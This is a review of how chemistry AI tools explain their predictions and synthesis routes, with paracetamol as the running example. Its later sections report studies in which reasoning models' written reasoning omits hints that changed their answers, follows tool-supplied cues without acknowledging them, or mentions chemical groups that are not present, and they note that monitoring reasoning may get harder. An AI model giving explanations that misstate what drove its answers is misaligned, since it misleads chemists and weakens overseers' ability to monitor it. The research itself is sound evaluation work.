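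Tracing the recommendation to its source shows a chemist what kind of evidence it is based on. 王 reports that many of the patents cover early drug research, where chemists want many molecules quickly and copy the solvent from earlier work. Manufacturers often drop solvents such as dichloromethane when they scale a reaction up. The database also ends in 2016 and does not record solvent amounts. A chemist planning a factory process therefore has good reason to discount a solvent that the model recommended because it is common in patents.

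### Attention maps

Transformers contain a component that looks like a ready-made explanation. For each token *i*, an attention head computes weights over all the tokens *j*, and uses them to average information from those tokens:

a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d),  output_i = Σⱼ a_ij v_j

The vectors *q*, *k* and *v* come from the network's learned numbers, and *d* is the number of entries in *q* and in *k*. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Anyone with access to the network can draw the weights as lines between atoms.

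The best argument for using attention weights to trace atoms is RXNMapper, which Philippe Schwaller and colleagues published in 2021. They trained a network to fill in hidden tokens in reaction SMILES, without labels showing which product atom came from which reactant atom. They then found an attention head that linked the corresponding atoms, and used its weights to build a program that maps atoms in new reactions. For paracetamol, such a map links the nitrogen in the product to the nitrogen in 4-aminophenol. The program's maps agreed closely with reference maps, and chemists now use it to prepare reaction data.

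This shows that the network holds correct information about where atoms go, but it doesn't explain why it predicts one product rather than another. The wrong isomer of paracetamol, with the acetyl group joined to the oxygen, has an equally tidy atom map.

A readable attention pattern also may not be what drives the output. A head may give a token a high weight while the vector *v* for that token contributes little, later layers may not use the head's result, and information can reach the output through other heads. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could often substitute very different attention weights in text classifiers with hardly any effect on the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a trained model would not produce weights chosen separately for each example. They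 also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation. A chemist who wants to know why the model chose nitrogen needs a causal explanation, which can be tested by switching off the head and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Changing the molecule

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. In 2022, Geemi Wellawatte, Aditi Seshadri and Andrew White developed a way to find such changes for models that predict molecular properties. Their software makes many slight variations of a molecule, runs each through the model and, among those that get a different prediction, keeps the ones most similar to the original. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

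The idea also applies to reactions. If both hydrogens on the nitrogen of 4-aminophenol are replaced with methyl groups, giving `CN(C)c1ccc(O)cc1`, the nitrogen can no longer form a stable amide, and the acetyl group should end up on the oxygen. One frequent pattern about amines would not be enough for a model to predict this change. If the model still attaches the acetyl group to the nitrogen, the chemist has found an error and a clue to its cause. Replacing fluorine in the Friedel–Crafts study worked the same way.

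She has to choose the changes carefully. Bulky groups beside the nitrogen shield it, but they also make the molecule less familiar and its string longer. A model may switch its answer because of the shielding or because the input is unusual. Placing the same groups beside the oxygen is a good control because the string is about as unusual, but the chemistry favours the nitrogen even more.

RetroExplainer, which Yu Wang and colleagues published in 2023, builds the explanation into the planner. It works backwards from a product in stages, such as breaking a bond, choosing the group to attach at the break and adjusting the hydrogens. Each stage gets a score. For paracetamol, the user could see the score for cutting the bond between nitrogen and acetyl separately from the score for completing the acetyl fragment as acetic anhydride. If a wrong proposal ranked first, she could find the stage at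 which its score overtook the others.

Because the total is made from these scores, they faithfully show how the ranking came about, which attention maps aren't guaranteed to do. The explanation is still shallow, since each stage's score comes from a neural network and doesn't show why that network preferred one bond to another. When the developers extended RetroExplainer to whole routes, 86.9% of the single steps in its 101 pathways matched reactions in the literature. This supports the chemistry of the routes but doesn't test the explanations.

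### Turning features into sentences

Scores and highlighted atoms are awkward for people who don't build models. XpertAI, a tool from Wellawatte and Schwaller, is meant to put them into words. The user supplies a table of compounds with a measured property, and XpertAI trains XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the property from features that a chemist can read. One set of these features is 167 yes-or-no questions about a molecule's structure.

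The program then ranks the features with SHAP or LIME. SHAP averages how much adding a feature to each possible combination of the others changes the prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for inputs similar to one example. GPT-4o then uses the top features and passages from scientific articles to write an explanation with citations.

Wellawatte and Schwaller tested XpertAI on five properties, including the solubility of 9,982 molecules and the flammability of 79. In one case, XpertAI's explanation included a possible way for a symmetry measure to affect a material's pore size, with a helpful note that the supplied articles did not describe such a relationship. The toxicity explanation is less convincing. XpertAI identified three features: tertiary amines, carbon–oxygen single bonds and atoms bonded to three oxygens. Wellawatte and Schwaller say the explanation agrees with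 reviews that link toxicity to aromatic amines and nitro groups, but neither is among those features.

A sentence from XpertAI can combine two claims. The first is that the XGBoost model relied on a feature, which SHAP computes from the model. The second is that the feature acts by a certain mechanism, which is GPT-4o's interpretation of the literature, because the XGBoost model contains no mechanisms. The XGBoost model is also a stand-in trained on the user's table, so the first claim only describes patterns in that table. XpertAI can therefore help a chemist form a hypothesis about solubility, but it cannot explain why a synthesis planner chose a step.

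### Reading features inside the network

Since 2025, several groups have looked for chemical concepts in the internal numbers of chemistry models. The difficulty is that a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the first network's numbers as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

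TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to the original numbers, *x*. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to stand for something more specific.

*Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to SMI-TED, a model that compresses a molecule into 768 numbers and can reconstruct the molecule from them. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, with 80 active at once. One feature identified molecules with a nitrate group perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.000 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms), while the best single neuron scored 0.056. Luck doesn't explain a gap that wide, even though the autoencoder had more chances to find a match, with eight times as many features as the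 model had neurons.

They also set individual features to zero and had SMI-TED generate the molecule from the altered numbers. Switching off a feature for carbonyl groups replaced the carbonyl with a five-carbon chain and left the core of the molecule unchanged. Switching off an amine feature turned an amine into a methyl group, and switching off a fluorine feature had a similar effect. These results are causal evidence, which attention maps usually lack. However, they are examples for three features, and the main text does not report how often the edits worked. The unexpected chain also suggests that the edits are not very precise.

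Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, studied an openly available version of another model, MolFormer. They found features in its middle layers that represent pairs of atoms in context. An amide activates a C=O feature and a C–N feature, while a carboxylic acid activates the same C=O feature and a C–O feature. Paracetamol is an amide and its wrong isomer is an ester, so such features could distinguish the two.

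Many features in the early layers tracked a token's position in the string, which may be why rewriting a molecule as a different but valid SMILES string can change a model's answer. Such rewrites disturbed MolFormer's internal numbers more than many errors that made the string invalid. In one case, changing the first character from `C` to `N` suppressed a position feature. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that such disturbances spread to later layers, but they base this on correlations, and switching the position features off would be a stronger test. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* applies a similar approach to a model that generates molecules and tests whether features detect substructures better than the model's raw internal numbers do.

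SMI-TED and MolFormer represent molecules and help to predict their properties, so this work has not yet explained a choice between reaction products. To explain one, a researcher could find the feature for the amino group in a reaction model, set it to zero while the model processes 4-aminophenol, and see whether the acetyl group moves to the oxygen in the predicted product.

### What works on a closed model

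Most of these methods need something that a company selling a general model over the internet does not provide.

| Method | What the user needs | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | The network's weights | No |
| Nearest training reactions | Internal numbers and the training data | No |
| Attention maps, sparse autoencoders | Internal numbers | Only by the developer |
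| Stage scores, as in RetroExplainer | A planner built to produce them | No |
| Counterfactual molecules | Answers to many questions | Yes |
| SHAP or LIME | Answers to very many questions | Yes, approximately |

Developers can inspect the internals of their own models. OpenAI has trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and Anthropic has done the same with one of its Claude 3 models, but customers have to take the results on trust. With downloadable weights, a laboratory can compute gradients and inspect features itself, but few developers of such models publish the full training data.

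Even if the chemist had the weights, integrated gradients would be less informative for a model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers. Much of the attribution for the final answer could go to a sentence in that reasoning, such as "the nitrogen is more reactive", and the chemist would then have to explain why the model wrote it.

Counterfactual molecules are the best choice for a closed model. They need no special access, and they test how the model behaves on slightly different compounds, which is what a chemist most wants to predict. SHAP requires far more queries. A molecule with eight reactive groups has 2⁸, or 256, combinations of groups present and absent, so collecting ten answers for each would take 2,560 queries. Sampling only some of the combinations reduces this number but makes the estimate less precise. Many of the combinations would also be molecules with quite different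 chemistry, so the average may not describe any of them well.

With only ten answers per molecule, chance can shift the result substantially. A chemist should therefore look for changes that reverse the answer nearly every time, and use compounds whose real products she already knows.

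## How do synthesis tools explain a route in words?

Testing a planner with altered molecules takes dozens of questions, and most chemists would rather read a paragraph beside the route. Several tools now generate such a paragraph. What it can explain depends on the language model's role, which is only to evaluate finished routes in some tools and to choose the steps in others.

### Synthegy: comments on finished routes

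Synthegy, from EPFL, uses a language model to judge how well synthesis routes fit a chemist's request. AiZynthFinder, a conventional open-source search program, first finds the routes without using the request. Software then converts each route into text that gives the SMILES strings of all the reactants and intermediates and the order of the reactions. The language model reads this text, comments on the reactions and scores the route's fit out of ten. The chemist gets the routes ranked by score.

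Suppose a chemist asks for a route to paracetamol that adds the acetyl group last. One candidate converts 4-nitrophenol into 4-aminophenol, then adds the acetyl group to the nitrogen. Another starts by attaching an acetyl group to a carbon of phenol's ring, and later rearranges the molecule so that a nitrogen sits between the ring and the acetyl group. The nitrophenol route might score 9, with a comment that acetylation comes last, as requested. The phenol route might score 2, although manufacturers have used it. The low score means that the route doesn't match her request, and isn't a warning about the chemistry.

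Bran and colleagues give an example in which the request was to form an imidazole ring (five atoms, two of them nitrogen) early in the route. The model wrote that step 4 forms the ring and comes fairly early, and it gave the route 9 out of 10. This comment is useful because it directs the chemist to one reaction that she can check against the diagram in a minute.

The language model's comments only partly explain the ranking, because the model scores each route separately. If one route gets 9 and another gets 8, neither comment contains a reason for the difference. The comments also can't explain where the routes came from, because the model took no part in the search. If a chemist asked it why every route on the list cuts the same bond, it could only guess, though its answer would probably be persuasive.

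### What the benchmark measured

Bran and colleagues built a benchmark of target molecules paired with requests. For each pair, they wrote a script that computes the score a route should get. If the request is to form a ring early, the script gives more points the further the ring-forming reaction is from the final product. A route without that reaction gets the minimum score. They then measured how closely the language model's scores correlated with the scripts' scores.

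The benchmark tests whether the model reads a route correctly. It doesn't test whether the reactions would work or whether the model's comments are sound, since a model could make a false remark about selectivity and still give the right score. It can also include only requests that somebody managed to script, although a language model is most useful for requests that are hard to script.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the test, did best. The scores from GPT-4o mini, a small model, were no better than random choice, even on short routes. A laboratory that switches to a small model to save money could miss this drop in quality, because the comments and scores would still come in the same format.

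All the models struggled with long routes. On the hardest target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pick out the routes that fitted the request, and it was far from perfect. The models tended to discuss several reactions as a group, which made them miss details, and they lost track of where a reaction sat in the route. Bran and colleagues also found a bias towards short, simplistic and optimistic answers, which they attribute partly to training. A model that reviews a route this way might approve steps 12 to 16 together and could easily miss a ketone that needed protecting at step 14. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so they can probably follow longer routes now, but this would need to be measured again.

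The researchers also tried Synthegy on published syntheses of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the natural product strychnine. Given a description of one synthesis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored that route highly and identified the reaction that matched the description, in one case within a 26-step route. But these syntheses are famous, so the model may have recognised some from its training text, which would make the task easier than reading a new route.

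### Explaining a single reaction

Synthegy can also work out a reaction's mechanism, the series of electron movements that turns the reactants into the product. Bran and colleagues allow two kinds of move. An ionisation weakens a bond by one order and leaves charges on the atoms, and an attack joins an atom with a lone pair to an atom with room for it. When paracetamol is made, one of the two bonds between a carbon and an oxygen in the anhydride breaks, and the nitrogen of 4-aminophenol attacks the carbon. The rules would equally allow the hydroxyl oxygen to attack. The language model scores each proposed move from 0 to 10, and a search can follow the high-scoring moves.

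On 12 test reactions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to score the correct move above five alternatives at every step. Random choice would be right 17% of the time. The model was always right on three reactions, but only 42% of the time on the hardest. Each prompt included the correct moves up to that point, so early mistakes couldn't affect later steps. On the longest mechanism, with 14 moves, the model was right 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, a program that always took the top-scoring move would get all 14 right in about 4% of attempts (0.79¹⁴). A proper search, however, can back up and try again.

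The prompt also contained the product. For paracetamol, the prompt would therefore show the acetyl group on the nitrogen. The model could explain how the group gets there, but the test would not establish whether the model can explain why the nitrogen reacts instead of the oxygen.

### Is 71.2% agreement high?

EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* summarised a double-blind study when the journal *Matter* published the Synthegy paper in April 2026. Thirty-six chemists made 368 valid evaluations, which matched the system's assessments 71.2% of the time on average. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 67% to 76%.

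Whether this is good depends on how often the chemists would have agreed with each other, and EPFL gives no figure for that. A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose that every evaluation is a choice between two routes, one of which is really better. A chemist picks the better one with probability *q*, Synthegy picks it with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

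Synthegy's 71.2% agreement with chemists could make it as good a judge as another chemist or a much worse one, depending on how often chemists agree with each other. If two chemists also agree 71.2% of the time, each of them is right about 83% of the time, and so is Synthegy. If they agree 90% of the time, each is right about 95% of the time and Synthegy only 74%, so it makes about five times as many mistakes.

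*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* had five chemists and pharmacists rate a model's answers with a detailed rubric, and their ratings reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Alpha is not a percentage of agreement but 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For a choice between two equally common options, 71.2% agreement corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.42. Chemists can therefore agree quite closely when a rubric defines each grade, although that was a different task.

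Chemists seem to agree less about strategy. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten chemists gave 1,040 ratings to 148 key steps without knowing which came from a published synthesis and which from a planner called SynthEx. The published steps scored slightly higher on strategic value, by an amount that depended on the rater. Synthegy's requests are also about strategy. If the 36 chemists disagreed among themselves, no tool could agree with all of them, and 71.2% agreement may be close to the maximum.

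The agreement also concerns the system's assessments, and EPFL does not report that the chemists graded the written comments, so the study is weak evidence about the explanations. In an updated version of their survey, Tharwani and colleagues consider the result stronger evidence of strategic ability than attention maps are, because outside experts did the judging. They add that agreeing with chemists doesn't show that a model reasons about mechanisms as a person would.

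### Synthelite: describing a step before choosing it

Ranking routes doesn't help if none of them is suitable. *Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 20 target molecules. AiZynthFinder found a route to all 20 when it could use any purchasable starting material. When the route had to begin from a particular material, it found a route to only one, so a language model reading its output would have had no suitable route to choose for the other 19.

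Synthelite, from the same EPFL group, therefore has the language model help generate the route. Before planning, a language model writes a one-sentence description of each of the about 40,000 reaction templates in AiZynthFinder's library, and software converts the sentences into lists of numbers so that it can find those with similar meanings. Planning then has two phases.

In the planning phase, the language model describes a backward step from the target in words, such as "disconnect the amide into an amine and an acetylating agent". Software retrieves the templates whose descriptions are closest, and the model picks one. The program applies it, and the model describes the next step, until it has a draft of the whole route. The model then criticises its draft and tries again, making three attempts in all. Because the templates supply the structures, the model doesn't have to write SMILES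 strings for the precursors.

In the refining phase, a conventional Monte Carlo tree search tries many variations of the draft and explores branches that do well more thoroughly. It samples reactions similar to those in the draft, favours popular templates, and looks for a version whose starting materials are all for sale.

In the planning phase, the model writes the sentence before a template is chosen, and the sentence helps determine which templates the model sees. This makes it a better candidate for explaining the step than a Synthegy comment. But the sentence describes what to do, and any reason the model adds may not be the reason it chose that step. The refining phase then weakens the link between text and route, because the search can replace a reaction after the model has described it, as the software in Wang and colleagues' planner can.

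On 190 difficult targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached purchasable materials for 62% with its three drafts alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 69%. With the tree search, both reached about 74%, so the search must have changed the draft to solve roughly one target in eight with Claude and one in twenty with Gemini. It may have altered other routes as well.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether chemists' requests affect the route. They extended the Synthegy benchmark to 27 combinations of molecule and request, with scripts to check whether each route complied:

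| Planner | Request met by the top route | Request met by at least one of several routes |
|---|---|---|
| AiZynthFinder, which ignores the request | 15 of 27 | 22 of 27 (20 routes) |
| Synthelite with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 26 of 27 (30 routes) |

AiZynthFinder never received the request, so its 15 successes were luck. This high baseline means that many of the requests were for something a planner would probably do anyway. Synthelite with GPT-5 did better than AiZynthFinder only when the comparison covered fewer than ten routes. In the starting-material test, which separates the planners more clearly, Synthelite succeeded on 19 of the 20 targets with Gemini, 15 with Claude and 12 with GPT-5. Tango\*, a specialised search method with no language model to explain its choices, reached 100%.

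One target contained a pyrazole ring, another five-membered ring with two nitrogens. With a neutral instruction, Claude proposed a route that never builds this ring. When asked to build it late, Claude proposed a route that forms it in the final step, and when asked to build it early, it moved the reaction towards the start. As with the altered molecules in the counterfactual tests, only one thing was changed, here the request, and the route changed with it, so "The ring comes last because you asked for that" is a well-supported explanation. The chemical reasons in the text don't have this support, because nobody varied them in the same way.

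The success rates of up to 95% in the paper's abstract measure compliance, which the scripts check, and don't mean 95% of the routes would work. To assess feasibility, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score routes from 1 to 10. Synthelite's routes generally scored higher than AiZynthFinder's, many of which got only 2 or 3. In one case, Claude criticised its own first draft because an amine might react twice, a free amine might poison the palladium catalyst, and one molecule had two bromine atoms that could both react. Its revised route used a different reaction and a protecting group, and Gemini's score rose from 5 to 10. This criticism is useful to a chemist because it records why the plan changed and names problems she can look up.

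The scores are less convincing. Gemini judged its own routes as well as the other models', and no chemist graded them. Each route also received the highest of three scores, because Gemini sometimes misread a reaction and marked a good route down. Taking the highest score also lets more bad routes through. If the judge overlooks a fatal step 20% of the time, at least one of three scores will miss it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The drug-discovery company XtalPi, which has its own planner to promote, warns in its *SureRoute technical report* (2026) against letting a model score its own output, particularly when developers then retrain it on the routes it scored highly.

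### RetroDFM-R: reasoning first, then an answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RETRODFM-R*, trained a specialist model to work backward from a product one step at a time. Given the product's SMILES string, the model writes a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces before its answer, and then the SMILES strings of the precursors. It uses no template library or separate judge, so the trace comes directly before the choice it appears to explain.

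RetroDFM-R learned to write these traces by imitating justifications from another model that had been shown the answers. The researchers began with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small general model that scored 0% on their test, and trained it on about 24 million examples, mostly of naming molecules and translating reactions. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each product together with the correct precursors and asked it to write a derivation as if it were working them out, because general models couldn't reliably solve hard cases from the product alone. RetroDFM-R learned to imitate 122,812 of these derivations.

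Reinforcement learning came next. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on the precursors, it can't favour a true account of the decision over a false one. Any text that tends to precede right answers will do. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by scoring the text as well:

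R = 1.0 × answer + 0.2 × format + 0.6 × agreement + 0.2 × soundness

Each term is 0 or 1. The answer must match the recorded precursors exactly. Another language model decides whether the precursors agree with the strategy in the text and whether the chemistry in the text is sound. Suppose the training record for paracetamol lists 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride:

| What the model does | Reward |
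|---|---|
| Compares nitrogen with oxygen, reports the comparison and gives the recorded precursors | 2.0 |
| Recalls a familiar pattern, writes the same text and gives the recorded precursors | 2.0 |
| Gives the recorded precursors after text that fits them but contains a chemical mistake | 1.8 |
| Proposes acetyl chloride instead of acetic anhydride, with sound text that fits | 1.0 |

Including the agreement term is better than rewarding the answer alone because it discourages text unrelated to the answer. Zhang and colleagues call it faithfulness, but it only compares two pieces of output, so it cannot distinguish the top two rows. To tell them apart, a researcher has to alter the text or the network and see whether the answer changes. The reward can also penalize a workable answer. In the bottom row, the model loses half its reward for disagreeing with the record, even though acetyl chloride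 would also make paracetamol.

On USPTO-50K, a standard set of about 50,000 patent reactions, RetroDFM-R's single answer matched the recorded precursors 60.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for GPT-5.2. With extra computation, RetroDFM-R reached 66.1%, ahead of the previous best method at 60.8%.

The higher figure comes from a vote among 2,000 answers. The program writes the product's SMILES string in 20 ways, generates 10 reasoning traces for each, samples 10 answers after every trace, and picks the most frequent answer. Dozens of traces may lead to that answer for different reasons, and it is unclear which of them a chemist should read as the explanation. The sampling also relies on one trace leading to several different answers, and when it does, the trace does not determine the choice.

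The model already had much of its accuracy when it was taught to reason before answering. With the same voting, it scored 55.0% after the initial training, 58.8% after imitating DeepSeek-R1 and 66.1% after reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the reasoning, since reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers directly.

### What chemists thought of the answers and the reasons

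In a double-blind test, three organic chemists compared RetroDFM-R's precursors with the recorded ones for 100 reactions where the two differed. Two chemists judged each pair, and the third decided when they disagreed. In 66% of cases, they preferred the model's answer or found both equally good. Many differences were trivial, such as a bromine in place of a chlorine. So exact matching understates how often the model is right, though in the other 34% of cases its answer was worse than the recorded one or too uncertain to judge.

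In a separate blind test, experts rated the models' reasoning for 100 reactions from 1 to 5. RetroDFM-R scored highest on every measure, averaging 4.21 for chemical soundness, 4.18 for whether the conclusion was faithful to the reasoning, and 3.69 for expert-level insight. It beat GPT-5.2 only slightly on soundness, even though GPT-5.2 matches the recorded precursors little more than a third as often. Some of GPT-5.2's mismatches are surely acceptable alternatives, but a chemist who judged the two models by how sound their reasoning looked would still badly underestimate the difference in their accuracy.

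Zhang and colleagues print one faulty trace, about a molecule with two double bonds that are several atoms apart. The trace wrongly describes them as conjugated, meaning separated by just one single bond, and suggests a reaction that depends on conjugation. An expert can catch the mistake by looking at the structure. The trace also mentions at least five ways to make the molecule without settling on one, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. Almost any sensible answer would be consistent with such a trace, so a match between the two gives the chemist very little information about the choice.

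The reasoning also covers only one step. To test longer routes, the researchers applied the model repeatedly to four drug-like molecules and looked for the published steps among its suggestions. For the asthma drug salmeterol, two of the four published steps ranked fourth. A planner that always took the top suggestion would have departed from the published route. The traces for the individual steps also would not explain why one order of steps is better than another.

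### ether0 and newer reasoning models

ether0, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse released in June 2025, applies a similar method to a wider range of problems. Siddharth Narayanan and colleagues describe it in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They took a general model with 24 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning on about 640,000 chemistry problems, including reaction prediction, retrosynthesis and the design of molecules with a given property. The model reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule, and a program checks the answer and its format. The reward doesn't include a grade for the chemistry in the reasoning, so ether0 is a clearer case than RetroDFM-R of training that leaves the explanation unsupervised. Its traces may still be informative, but their accuracy as accounts of the decision would be a by-product.

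General models have since planned whole routes, as in Anthropic's blind tests, and a written argument for a whole route explains much more than a trace for a single step. SynthEx also plans complete routes, and in its blind test, chemists' ratings did not distinguish its key steps from the others. But the test included only the 47 of 70 targets for which SynthEx had found a strategy like the published one, and its routes were often longer. The result is therefore good evidence for those steps but weaker evidence for the strategies.

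Better models do not necessarily write more reliable text. XtalPi reports that leading models in its own evaluation often wrote confident, professional-sounding routes that nobody could carry out, and that using larger models did not solve this. XtalPi sells a remedy, so it has an interest in reporting the problem. However, the ratings of GPT-5.2's reasoning support the same conclusion, and the chemists who gave them did not know which model's text they were reading.

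| Tool | What generates the route | What the text explains | Who checked it | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthegy | AiZynthFinder's search | How well a finished route fits a request | 36 chemists judged alongside the system; no reported grading of its comments | Correlation with scripted scores; 71.2% average agreement with chemists |
| Synthelite | A language model picks templates, then a tree search revises the draft | The intended steps, and faults in earlier drafts | A language model scored the routes; chemists did not | Requests met: 24 of 27 with the top route; required starting material used: 19 of 20 |
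| RetroDFM-R | The language model, one step at a time | Why a bond is a good place to cut | A language model during training; experts for 100 reactions | Recorded precursors matched: 60.4%, or 66.1% with voting; soundness of reasoning: 4.21 out of 5 |
| ether0 | The language model, for single problems | How the answer follows, in the model's own words | A program checked only the answer and format during training | Correct answers to chemistry problems |

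## Do written explanations show how the model decided?

The experts who graded RetroDFM-R's reasoning couldn't tell from reading it whether the model had used that reasoning to choose the precursors. Nobody can yet read a language model's reasons directly from its network, so researchers test an explanation by adding a hint to the question, corrupting the reasoning, or altering a fact described as decisive in the explanation, then checking whether the answer changes.

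### Planting a hint

Suppose a chemist asks a model which atom of 4-aminophenol the acetyl group attaches to, and it correctly answers nitrogen. She asks again, adding that a famous professor believes it is the oxygen. If the model switches to oxygen and explains only that hydroxyl groups are more reactive, its explanation omits the professor's opinion, which is what changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons.

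Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice exam questions with and without six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or an answer key hidden in the question's data. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. It did so in 25% of cases for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a chemist shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign that nothing was left out.

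Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The choice of judge does matter. For the hint about a professor's opinion, a method that began by searching for telltale phrases put the rate at 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, put it at 53.9% for the same texts. A disclosure rate therefore depends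 on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

Young also searched the reasoning traces and final answers for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. He concludes that the models suppress acknowledgment of the hints when they answer. Some of the gap could arise because short answers to multiple-choice questions have little room to mention a hint. Either way, a chemist who receives only a finished route never sees the text most likely to mention what influenced the model.

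Agents raise a further problem because much of their information comes from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes a test of 15 open-weight models that received a preference either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. When the preference came from a tool, all 15 were more likely to follow it without acknowledging it. If the same holds in chemistry, an agent's reasoning may omit the database entry that decided its choice of solvent.

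OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable.

An explanation that omits a hint that changed the model's answer is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to reconsider the oxygen, and the explanation might accurately describe what the model considered next. An explanation that does mention the professor's influence may also be wrong about everything else the model did.

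Some planners give the language model something similar to a planted hint, though chemists' questions don't usually contain one. Wang and colleagues' planner, for example, shows the model known routes to similar molecules. A developer could remove one of these routes, see whether the plan changes, and check whether the original justification mentioned using it.

### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the questions the same and changed the model's reasoning. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each sample off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model already gave its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences did not change it.

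Removing the model's written reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without written reasoning.

In a second experiment, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there, which gave a similar ranking of the tests. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that deleting text shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error shows whether wrong reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

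Lanham and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning improves accuracy through something other than its meaning. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model had as much text to process but its accuracy didn't improve, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the specific wording probably didn't encode useful information beyond its meaning.

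On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than a model with 175 billion did. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning first. Similarly, a synthesis planner that has seen paracetamol thousands of times may not need reasoning to name it, but may depend heavily on reasoning for an unfamiliar ring closure. Testing the planner only on textbook compounds like paracetamol would then underestimate how much its reasoning matters in research.

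If damaging the written reasoning changes the answer, the text had some influence, but it may omit other influences. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the planted mistake. Lanham and colleagues add that an explanation written after the decision can still be faithful. They could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, so they could only rule out particular ways an explanation could be unfaithful.

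### Wrong reasons beside right molecules

Few of these tests use chemistry, and the chemistry tests described here cover single molecules or reactions rather than whole synthesis routes. The rates from exam questions can't substitute for the missing evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that even the settings researchers use to validate faithfulness tests are tied to particular tasks, which limits how well their results apply to other tasks.

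An advantage of chemistry is that software can check some of the reasoning, such as whether a molecule contains an amide. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), Li, Ren and colleagues used this to test four open-weight models, including ether0 and the model introduced in *Chem-R* (2025). Their software looked for invented functional groups, which are groups that a reasoning trace mentions but that don't appear in the question, the answer or the reference solution, if there is one.

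One task was to turn a written description of a molecule into SMILES. Chem-R got 41% of the molecules exactly right, but in about three in ten of these correct answers, the reasoning trace included at least one chemical group that the molecule doesn't have. In one example, the trace described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none.

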